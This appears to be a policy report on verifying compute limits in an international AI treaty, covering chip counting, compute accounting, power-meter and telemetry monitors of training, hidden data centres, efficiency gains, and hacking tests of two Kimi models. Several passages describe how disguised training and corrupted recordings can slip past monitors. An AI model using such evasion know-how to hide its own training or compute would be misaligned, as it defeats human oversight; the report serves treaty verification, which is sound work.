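An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 TFLOP/s (990 trillion operations per second) in the usual 16-bit number format. Sixteen of them, the largest group that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, have a combined peak of 15,840 TFLOP/s. Real training runs are slower, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The table shows how long training would take at peak speed and at a more typical 40% of peak, and how adding chips changes that time.

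| Chips and speed | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, full speed | 7 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 16 H100s, 40% | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1,000 H100s, full speed | 3 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 H100s, 40% | 7 hours | 29 days | 292 days |
| 10,000 H100s, 40% | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

An inspector who wants to rule out a violation has to assume that the chips ran at full speed, since the other state may use them more efficiently than expected. The resulting ceiling can be far above the compute actually used. For DeepSeek-V3, 2.66 million chip-hours at the chips' 8-bit peak of about 1,980 TFLOP/s give a ceiling of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost six times the actual pre-training total. The lower peak speed that Epoch AI used gives 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who knew only the chip-hours and the peak speed could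 not have ruled out that the model exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

A chip count is most useful for small sites, where it can rule out that anyone trained a covered model in the time available. It is much less informative for a large commercial data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform at most about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but its owner may have spent the whole period serving customers.

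### Accounting for chip-hours

At a large site, inspectors have to find out what the chips were used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) describes compute accounting, in which the owner keeps a register of every job run on its chips. Inspectors check the register, then work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

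The precision inspectors need depends on the threshold. A site with ten thousand H100s can perform at most 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would use 1.3% of that, so inspectors would have to account for 98.7% of the site's capacity to rule one out. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, 87% would be enough.

Some ways of checking the register need no new technology. Inspectors can visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, with access to digital records and the right to question employees. It argues that an unapproved training run would then be extremely difficult to hide.

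Limiting network speeds between chips could prevent many large training runs without anyone reading the owner's code. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange a lot of data, whereas chips that serve customers mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. The method would suit a high compute threshold much better than a low one. At 40% of peak speed, a group of 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only about 228 days to reach 10^24 and a little over two days to reach 10^22.

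The most precise check is to repeat part of the declared work, an idea the AI researcher Yo Shavit developed in 2023. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, together with the data and code it used in between. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the copy saved at the end. If it does, they have good evidence that the declared training happened, and they can calculate the number of operations from the code and data. Inspectors would have to do this in a data centre that both states trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

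Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a share p of a site's records is false, the chance that k randomly chosen records include at least one false one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that 3,200 checks would detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence, however many records the site has. If 1.3% of the records were false, about 250 checks would give the same confidence. The formula holds only if each check gives a clear answer, which is difficult to achieve because AI computations do not always produce exactly the same output when repeated.

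### Methods available now and methods in development

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed account of how these methods could fit together. They describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips, which could log what the chips do;
- network taps, which intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters;
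- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself, so one could fail without ruining the whole system. States could introduce whistleblower programmes and interviews with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government with loyal staff. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers improve them substantially.

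Their analysis also covers only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. They warn that verifying smaller-scale computing would have to be more precise and intrude on less powerful clusters and even consumer hardware. Their conclusions therefore give little support to a treaty that tries to control training runs of 10^22 FLOP.

Several 2026 experiments tested whether an outsider can recognise training from a chip's electricity use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), by Gargiulo and Kulp, used 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The software separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models it had not encountered. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), by Rahman and Tajdari,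 instead used the readings that chips routinely report about themselves. This method was 98% accurate across nine types of chip, but between 43% and 87% accurate on the hardest examples of deliberately disguised training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor to recognise only permitted work and flag anything else. In tests on one H200 chip, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour. The method also depends on complete and honest recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson found that with corrupted recordings, the monitor could miss training without any sign of a fault.

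A single meter on a building's power supply would be cheaper to install and easier to protect. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for the rhythm of training, in which chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and communication. Their method detected at least 96% of unconcealed runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a full day, it caught at least 87% of runs that used the most successful form of concealment they tried. In small-scale training, that concealment nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result, and sometimes more than tripled it. The power readings were simulated, so the method still needs a test at a real data centre. Other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off.

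These experiments all identify the type of work, but a compute threshold concerns the amount. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to estimate how much undeclared work a power meter could fail to rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity over the period. The energy needed for an operation varies so much that the meter constrains the total only weakly. Even if an inspector also knew the number format of the declared work, the largest amount that could escape notice was between 41% and 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because a chip performs more operations per second in some formats than in others.

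The figure fell to 5.9% under several further conditions, one of which requires a method of observing the chip's clock speed that nobody can yet deploy. At the site with 10,000 H100s, the same share would still allow about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, more than four times MIRI's training limit. Power readings can alert inspectors to an undeclared run, but inspectors cannot use them to confirm that a declared run stayed below a threshold.

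Engineers have begun to build some of the other equipment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo says it is building a pilot system for re-running work, with network taps on a rack of H200s. According to the same article, the startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes its results, including failures.

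In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, judged that no AI verification technology was mature and that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side. IFP thinks governments that wanted a reliable agreement immediately would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres.

### Finding undeclared chips

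Accounting for declared chips achieves little if a state can train models on undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten divide treaty enforcement into three tasks, which are keeping monitored sites within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first of these to become unmanageable as the compute threshold falls.

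They are more confident about monitored sites. If inspectors still have doubts about what the chips are doing, the parties can cut the power to the whole building. New chips are also fairly easy to track because they depend on a few suppliers: TSMC, the three companies that make the high-speed memory they need, and ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If states tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would only need to search for hidden chips when the treaty began.

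That search works much better for large sites. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building, so satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

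The 10 MW figure comes from one open study, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, so the true limit is uncertain. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Electricity records could help where the local power company cooperates, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a group of 100 H100s.

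Only a minority of chips can be located from public information. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. A determined search could find more, because the catalogue includes only large sites and uses only public sources. Epoch AI has also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, though not necessarily to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

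These limits on detection matter most for a low threshold. At 40% of peak speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take three days to break a ban at 10^24 FLOP, but eight years to break one at 10^27. Satellites alone could therefore support the higher ban but would be almost useless for the lower one.

Even the higher ban is less secure if a state tries hard to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say outsiders could not then completely rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in less than ten months. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have to provide the remaining assurance, as they do in other areas of arms control. A treaty that had to lower its threshold as training methods improved would depend more on these sources each year.

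### Disputes about what to count

A compute threshold applies to a model, but inspectors see jobs on particular chips, so a treaty needs rules for deciding which jobs belong to which model. Without such rules, two states could agree on every chip-hour and still disagree about a model's total training compute.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP in spring and continues from the same weights in autumn with another 5 × 10^24. Each job is below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but together they exceed it. The EU's rules would add them together, and a treaty could do the same, but inspectors would need to know which weights the second job started from. If the developer recorded a fingerprint of the weights at the beginning and end of every job, inspectors could connect the two jobs without seeing the weights.

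Synthetic data is harder to trace, because a model writing training examples does the same kind of computation as one serving customers. If DeepSeek-V3 wrote 10 trillion tokens and its developer kept the best trillion for training, generating the text would take about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than a fifth of V3's own pre-training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, all of this compute counts toward the total for the model trained on the text. But an inspector could not distinguish it from ordinary use with a power meter or network limit, and would have to find out where the text went.

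The choice of rule matters even more for distillation, the training of a model on a larger parent's outputs, because the Commission leaves the parent out of the count. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If its parent were the size of DeepSeek-V3, adding the parent's pre-training would multiply the total by 28. States could reasonably choose either rule. Excluding the parent leaves out much of the computation behind the new model's abilities, but including it could make a small company responsible for training that another company did in another country.

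Post-training has become hard to classify as training or inference, as well as hard to count. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers (inference), and the developer then adjusts its weights (training). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as the two become more alike. It adds that methods for telling them apart work only while they leave different traces. A treaty could avoid the question by counting all the computation in a reinforcement learning job, though this would make the total larger.

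The choice of number format can double the number of operations counted in a training run. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 624 trillion in an 8-bit one. The 8-bit operations use whole numbers, so they are not strictly floating-point operations, and a treaty that counted only FLOP would leave them out. President Biden's executive order avoided this gap by counting both kinds, while MIRI's draft converts between formats and takes the higher total.

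For most of these disputes, it is easier to write a rule into the treaty than to check in a data centre that developers are following it. Counting only pre-training in one standard format would be simple to check, but it would miss a growing part of what makes models capable. If the treaty also counted synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning, it would measure the effort behind a model more closely, but inspectors would have to learn much more about how each developer works.

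### The secrets that inspection exposes

An inspector who confirms a FLOP total learns nothing about making a nerve agent, but could learn other things that a rival would value. Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring who owns chips and declaring how the chips are used. Declaring ownership is less sensitive. A rival could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. Declarations of use are much more sensitive because, in the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, they include model weights, training data and code. A rival that stole these could copy the model, including any dangerous abilities.

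Proposals for verification try to limit the information that leaves the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit between a data centre and the outside world and compute a fingerprint of everything that passes through. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, and the data centre would keep the original data. If inspectors challenged a record, the data centre would send the original data to a protected facility for checking, and the inspectors would see only the result. An optical splitter would give the data centre a copy of the signal going to the inspectors, so it could confirm that nothing else was leaving.

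Neither state would have to trust a processor the other had made, which removes one of the main obstacles to confidential testing between rivals. The device exists only as a design, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it harder to take the results of secret work out of a data centre but would not directly prevent the work. The design also assumes that somebody else provides the protected facility.

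| Check | What a rival could learn | How proposals limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Location, capacity and security arrangements | Future chips could report a general location, with no visit |
| Power metering | When the site trains models | The meter's readings stay in the building |
| Network taps | The volume and timing of traffic | Inspectors receive only fingerprints |
| Re-running declared work | Weights, code and data, if the facility leaks | Only a verdict leaves the facility |
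| Inspectors working among staff | Research plans and working methods, as well as compute | Few technical limits, so much depends on the inspectors |

IFP mentions another possibility, in which a trusted AI system would examine the sensitive material, report only whether the state had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. The two states would first have to agree on a system that neither could manipulate.

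The more precise compute checks rely on much the same technology as a secret weapons test. If two states trusted a sealed facility enough to re-run a training job there, one of them could bring its weapons questions to the same facility and test the model directly. Critics of compute thresholds could fairly raise this objection where secrecy is concerned, but a compute figure can also be checked against other evidence, unlike a model's score on a weapons test. If the re-run confirmed a total that the site's chips could not have reached in the time, state A would know that something was wrong.

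The threshold also determines how many sites have to reveal more than their chip count. An H100 running at full speed for a year performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. If smaller sites could not combine their work, inspectors enforcing a ban at 10^27 FLOP would need to ask what the chips were doing only at sites with more than about 32,000 H100s, while a ban at 10^24 FLOP would require them to ask at every site with more than about 32.

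## How far compute still tracks weapons-relevant capability

Inspectors from state A may confirm that state B trained a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, but the model's capability also depends on when it was trained, because developers get more capability from the same amount of compute every year. The usefulness of a compute threshold depends on how fast they improve, and on whether a model's ability to help with weapons rises with compute as its general ability does.

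Compute is still the main factor in the general ability of the best models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance.

Among all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even models from the same developer differed widely. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times more efficient than one at the 10th. A compute threshold is therefore fairly good at identifying the most capable current models but much worse at ranking the rest. This weakness matters for a weapons treaty if models well behind the frontier are already dangerous.

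### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability gained per unit of training compute. Researchers measure its growth by estimating how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level of performance. If reaching a given score took 10^25 FLOP last year and takes 5 × 10^24 this year, efficiency has doubled. Despite the name, the measure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

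The usual baseline is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Ho's team fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the team found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of about 2.7 times a year, often rounded to three, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year and attributes it to a 2024 study. This is almost certainly the same result as Ho's, so it should not count as separate evidence.

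Ho has since pointed out that the statistical model in that work wrongly assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues made a new estimate from their capability scores for 179 models. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

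C = k × log F + b

Here k is the amount by which capability rises for each unit increase in log F, where F is training compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To estimate k, the team needed families of models that differed in size but not in method. They had enough data for three, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), and the average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. For capability to stay the same, log F must fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year.

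The estimate of six times a year is very uncertain, mostly because k is uncertain. It would be four with LLaMA 2 alone and twenty with LLaMA 3.1 alone. Across the three families, the estimates range from one (no improvement) to fifty. When the team looked at the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones, they got nine times a year, with a range from three to forty.

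Another estimate of k, made from all the models at once, was 2.7 times a year, though this method counts some gains from better algorithms as gains from compute. Direct comparisons between models of similar capability gave a median of about 10 times a year, with individual results ranging from 2 to 400. An ordinary regression gave 20.

The same equation implies that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute were held constant. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on this scale, so developers who never exceeded a given compute threshold would make a gain of that size in about three and a half years. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, it could take anywhere from two to ten years.

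Estimates published in 2026 still disagree about how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviewed the published figures and gave a best guess of a factor of ten a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three to sixty. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared across the industry reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of their study period. The midpoints of those parts are about 20 months apart, so the rate is roughly a factor of 3.5 a year.

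Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments instead of analysing existing models. They took a published training method and a public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with the different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP each. At the largest size, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The combined improvement was a factor of 1.57 a year. Patel and Han say this is lower than other estimates because they used fairly easy benchmarks and public methods, and because some innovations help only large models.

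| Source | Evidence | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models on one benchmark | About 3.5 times | Not stated as a yearly rate |
| Patel and Han | Experiments up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |
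| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement of published estimates | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

The number of years before a capability drops below a threshold depends on two things, the yearly gain in efficiency and the factor by which the compute requirement has to fall:

years = log(factor) / log(yearly gain)

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today. The table gives the time until developers could reach it with less.

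| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 5.1 | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| 2 times | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

A treaty that banned training above 10^24 FLOP would at first keep developers a hundredfold below the dangerous level. If the compute needed to reach a given capability kept falling at the historical rate of threefold a year, that margin would be gone after about four years. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, it would last two years, about as long as MIRI expected an agreement to take to come into effect.

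*The Closing Window* distinguishes two consequences of rising training efficiency. At monitored sites, the parties would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capability. Elsewhere, developers would eventually be able to train dangerous models on small groups of unmonitored chips. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at full speed. That would be enough to train a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today once efficiency had risen two-hundredfold, which would take 4.8 years if efficiency tripled every year, three years if it rose sixfold and 2.3 years if it rose tenfold. *The Closing Window* concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

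These calculations assume that progress continues at a constant rate and that small training runs benefit from it as much as large ones.

### Whether small training runs improve as fast as large ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that small runs have benefited much less. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Most of the savings were modest. Multiplied together, they implied a combined gain of 21.7 times, but a model with all the tested innovations was only 7.9 times more efficient than the old design they compared it with.

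Two changes made a much larger difference, because their benefit grew with the size of the training run. The more important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers, the type behind most current language models. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach modest accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times less to reach higher accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated that the first scaled-up Transformers improved efficiency 352 times. The other change was correcting how parameters and training data are balanced as models grow, which improved efficiency an estimated 3.7 times at the same scale.

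Together they could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 for a run of about 10^22 FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain might be only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the improvement in computer chips. At that rate, about 1.35 times a year, the hundredfold margin in the earlier example would last 15 years.

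A low threshold might therefore erode more slowly than figures from the frontier suggest. If a new method cut the compute needed by a factor of ten for a run of 10^26 FLOP but only by a factor of two for a run of 10^23, developers who had to stay below 10^23 would get only the smaller benefit. A cap would also end the gains that come from using existing methods at ever larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency relative to LSTMs seems to grow by 63% a year simply because developers keep making them larger. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at a factor of two.

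It would be risky to base a treaty on this finding. A run of 10^16 FLOP takes one H100 about ten seconds and is a millionth of the lowest threshold in MIRI's draft. That threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is close to the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues found the much larger gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. Their results give no reason to expect a treaty threshold to erode as slowly as 1.35 times a year.

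The experiments also used Transformers with at most 29 million parameters, so the estimates for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues relied on other studies, not their own experiments, for training data and mixture-of-experts designs. They covered innovations only up to 2023, which leaves out most of the recent work on reinforcement learning, reasoning and agents. They measured progress by error in predicting text, which does not directly measure the ability to carry out a task. Ho and colleagues wanted to check whether efficiency gains depended on scale, but their data included too few models.

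Mertens and colleagues found rapid improvement in small models. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% on their benchmark (after a correction for guessing) had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. Within about two years, a major developer had reached that score with a fiftieth of the compute. With minor developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

The two studies disagree largely because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues isolated particular design changes. The small models in the other study also benefited from better data, from training on the outputs of larger models, and perhaps from tuning for the type of question in the benchmark. Looking for the smallest model that reaches a score also selects exceptional models instead of typical ones. But a treaty has to deal with exceptional models, since one dangerous model below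 the threshold may be enough to cause harm.

A treaty could itself change this pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress has mostly favoured large training runs. But it suggests that developers facing a long-term limit on compute might learn to make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If a treaty limited every developer to runs below 10^24 FLOP, much of the industry's research would go into improving those runs, unless the treaty also restricted that research, as MIRI's draft does.

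### Gains that a pre-training count misses

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency describe pre-training, because developers publish little about the compute they use afterwards. Several recent improvements in AI models came from outside pre-training, and a threshold based on pre-training compute would not reflect them.

Post-training is the most important of these. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times more pre-training compute. A reasoning model pre-trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then match a conventional model pre-trained with 2 × 10^25, but a treaty threshold of 10^25 FLOP for pre-training would cover only the conventional model. Counting post-training compute toward the threshold would help only a little unless the reinforcement learning used a lot of compute, which the first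 phase for DeepSeek-R1 did not.

Inference compute can also substitute for training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more compute to train it. If the trade-off works equally well in reverse, a developer just below the threshold could match a model trained with at least ten times more compute by letting its own model work ten times longer on each answer. Running models for longer is also becoming more affordable. Among models with published weights, better algorithms alone have cut the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark of difficult science questions by a factor of about 3.2 a year (range 1.5 to 6.8).

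Distillation can save a great deal of training compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute. Because distillation mostly spreads abilities that a larger training run has already reached, it is less of a concern for a treaty meant to prevent models more powerful than today's. It could be a serious gap in a treaty about weapons. If one existing model can give dangerous help and its owner lets people use it freely, others could train small models on its answers while staying far below the compute threshold.

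Better tools and instructions can make a model more capable without further training. They raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting software flaws from 5% to 71%. A treaty can't measure such improvements in training FLOP, and the model's developer may not even know about them, because users can build the tools themselves.

### Hacking ability in two Kimi models

Two models that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026 show how loosely hacking ability can follow compute and general ability. The first, Kimi K3, came out in July and has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's overall performance was behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol among the models the company compared.

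K3 was considerably further behind at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Another test used 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs program code. The best models ran code of their own choosing, the most severe outcome, in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. If two governments had relied on general benchmarks, they would have overestimated K3's hacking ability.

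Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. It has the same base model as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which included much more reinforcement learning (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot tested both models on exploiting real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), and one version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%.

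Moonshot did not release that version because it planned to publish the model's weights and did not want to give everyone greater hacking abilities. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. The released model solved 81% of the tasks.

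| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

Removing the cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Compute would hardly distinguish the two versions, because Moonshot could train both in much the same way. But the extra post-training mattered more than the choice of data, since even without that material K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. A threshold that counted only pre-training compute would treat K3 and K3.1 Pro as the same size, so a treaty that used it would cover both or neither.

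Outside tests suggest that the released model can still hack well. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, though neither model completed the hardest network AISI tried. K3.1 Pro was the first model with published weights to reach that level. General coding skill probably carries over to hacking, so a developer can't remove the ability entirely by removing examples of attacks from the training data. Anyone who downloads the weights could also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

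Inference also matters for this kind of test. AISI and CAISI allowed K3 up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the network, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, processing that many tokens would take roughly 7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than 1/400,000 of its pre-training compute. An attacker could make hundreds of attempts without using enough compute to be noticed under a treaty on training.

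### Specialised biological models

Compute may be an even poorer guide to the danger of models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Heim and Koessler estimate that these models need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. If so, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss biological models that are just as advanced in their own field but were trained with only 10^23 FLOP.

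A lower threshold for biology would also cover harmless models, as Hooker's example of xTrimoPGLM suggests. That protein model used less than a fifth of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. How much a biological model could contribute to a weapon depends heavily on which organisms are in its data and what it learns to predict about them, and a FLOP count measures neither.

It is also unclear how quickly a biological threshold would become outdated, because the efficiency estimates above all come from language models. The closest comparison may be image recognition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition performance halved every nine months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. This is similar to the historical rate for language models, though the interval for the halving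 time runs from four to 25 months. If biological models improved at the nine-month rate, a capability that took 10^23 FLOP would take 10^22 after two and a half years, which sixteen H100s could perform in a week.

General-purpose models can also operate specialised ones as tools. For example, a language model might help a novice choose a biological model, run it and interpret the output. The training compute of each model would be a poor guide to what the two could do together.

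### The missing curve for weapons

No public study appears to have measured how much help with nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber weapons models give at each level of training compute. Negotiators would need this measurement to choose a threshold from evidence. The joint assessment of K3 includes a chart of hacking ability, but it plots ability against model release date rather than training compute.

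*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for each of six ordinary benchmarks, the score that only the best models reach at a given level of pre-training compute. It uses results from about 5,000 existing model versions and new tests of another 2,000. A treaty would need this upper limit more than an average, because it has to allow for the most dangerous model somebody could train below the threshold.

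Zhang and colleagues then found that limits based on older models still held well for newer ones on four of the six benchmarks, with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising, so the same amount of compute produced higher scores in each generation. Mertens and colleagues also found a looser connection between compute and performance in mathematics. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, models at the 90th and 10th percentiles differed 186-fold in efficiency, compared with 41-fold on the general benchmark. The researchers suggest that some developers had worked particularly hard on mathematics.

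Help with weapons could follow either pattern. In hacking, as in mathematics, a computer can often check whether an attempt succeeded. That makes hacking well suited to reinforcement learning, which could explain the large improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro. A computer cannot check whether instructions for making a pathogen would work in a laboratory, so progress in this area may depend more on data and general knowledge.

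A curve relating training compute to weapons-relevant capability would be much harder to produce than one for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues could run the same questions on thousands of models at little cost, but an uplift study needs a group of people for every model it tests. Researchers would also need each model's training compute, which most leading developers keep secret, and would have to repeat the work as post-training and tools improved. Until somebody does this, estimates of how fast a weapons threshold erodes will rest on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding.

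## Who sets and revises the number when the tests are secret

Suppose two governments have agreed to define covered models by training compute and now have to write a number into the treaty. State A proposes 10^24 FLOP because, on its tests, some models above that threshold give real help with a nerve agent. State B proposes 10^26 because, on its own tests, no model below that threshold does. Neither will show the other its tests, so they have the same dispute as before, but over a number instead of a particular model.

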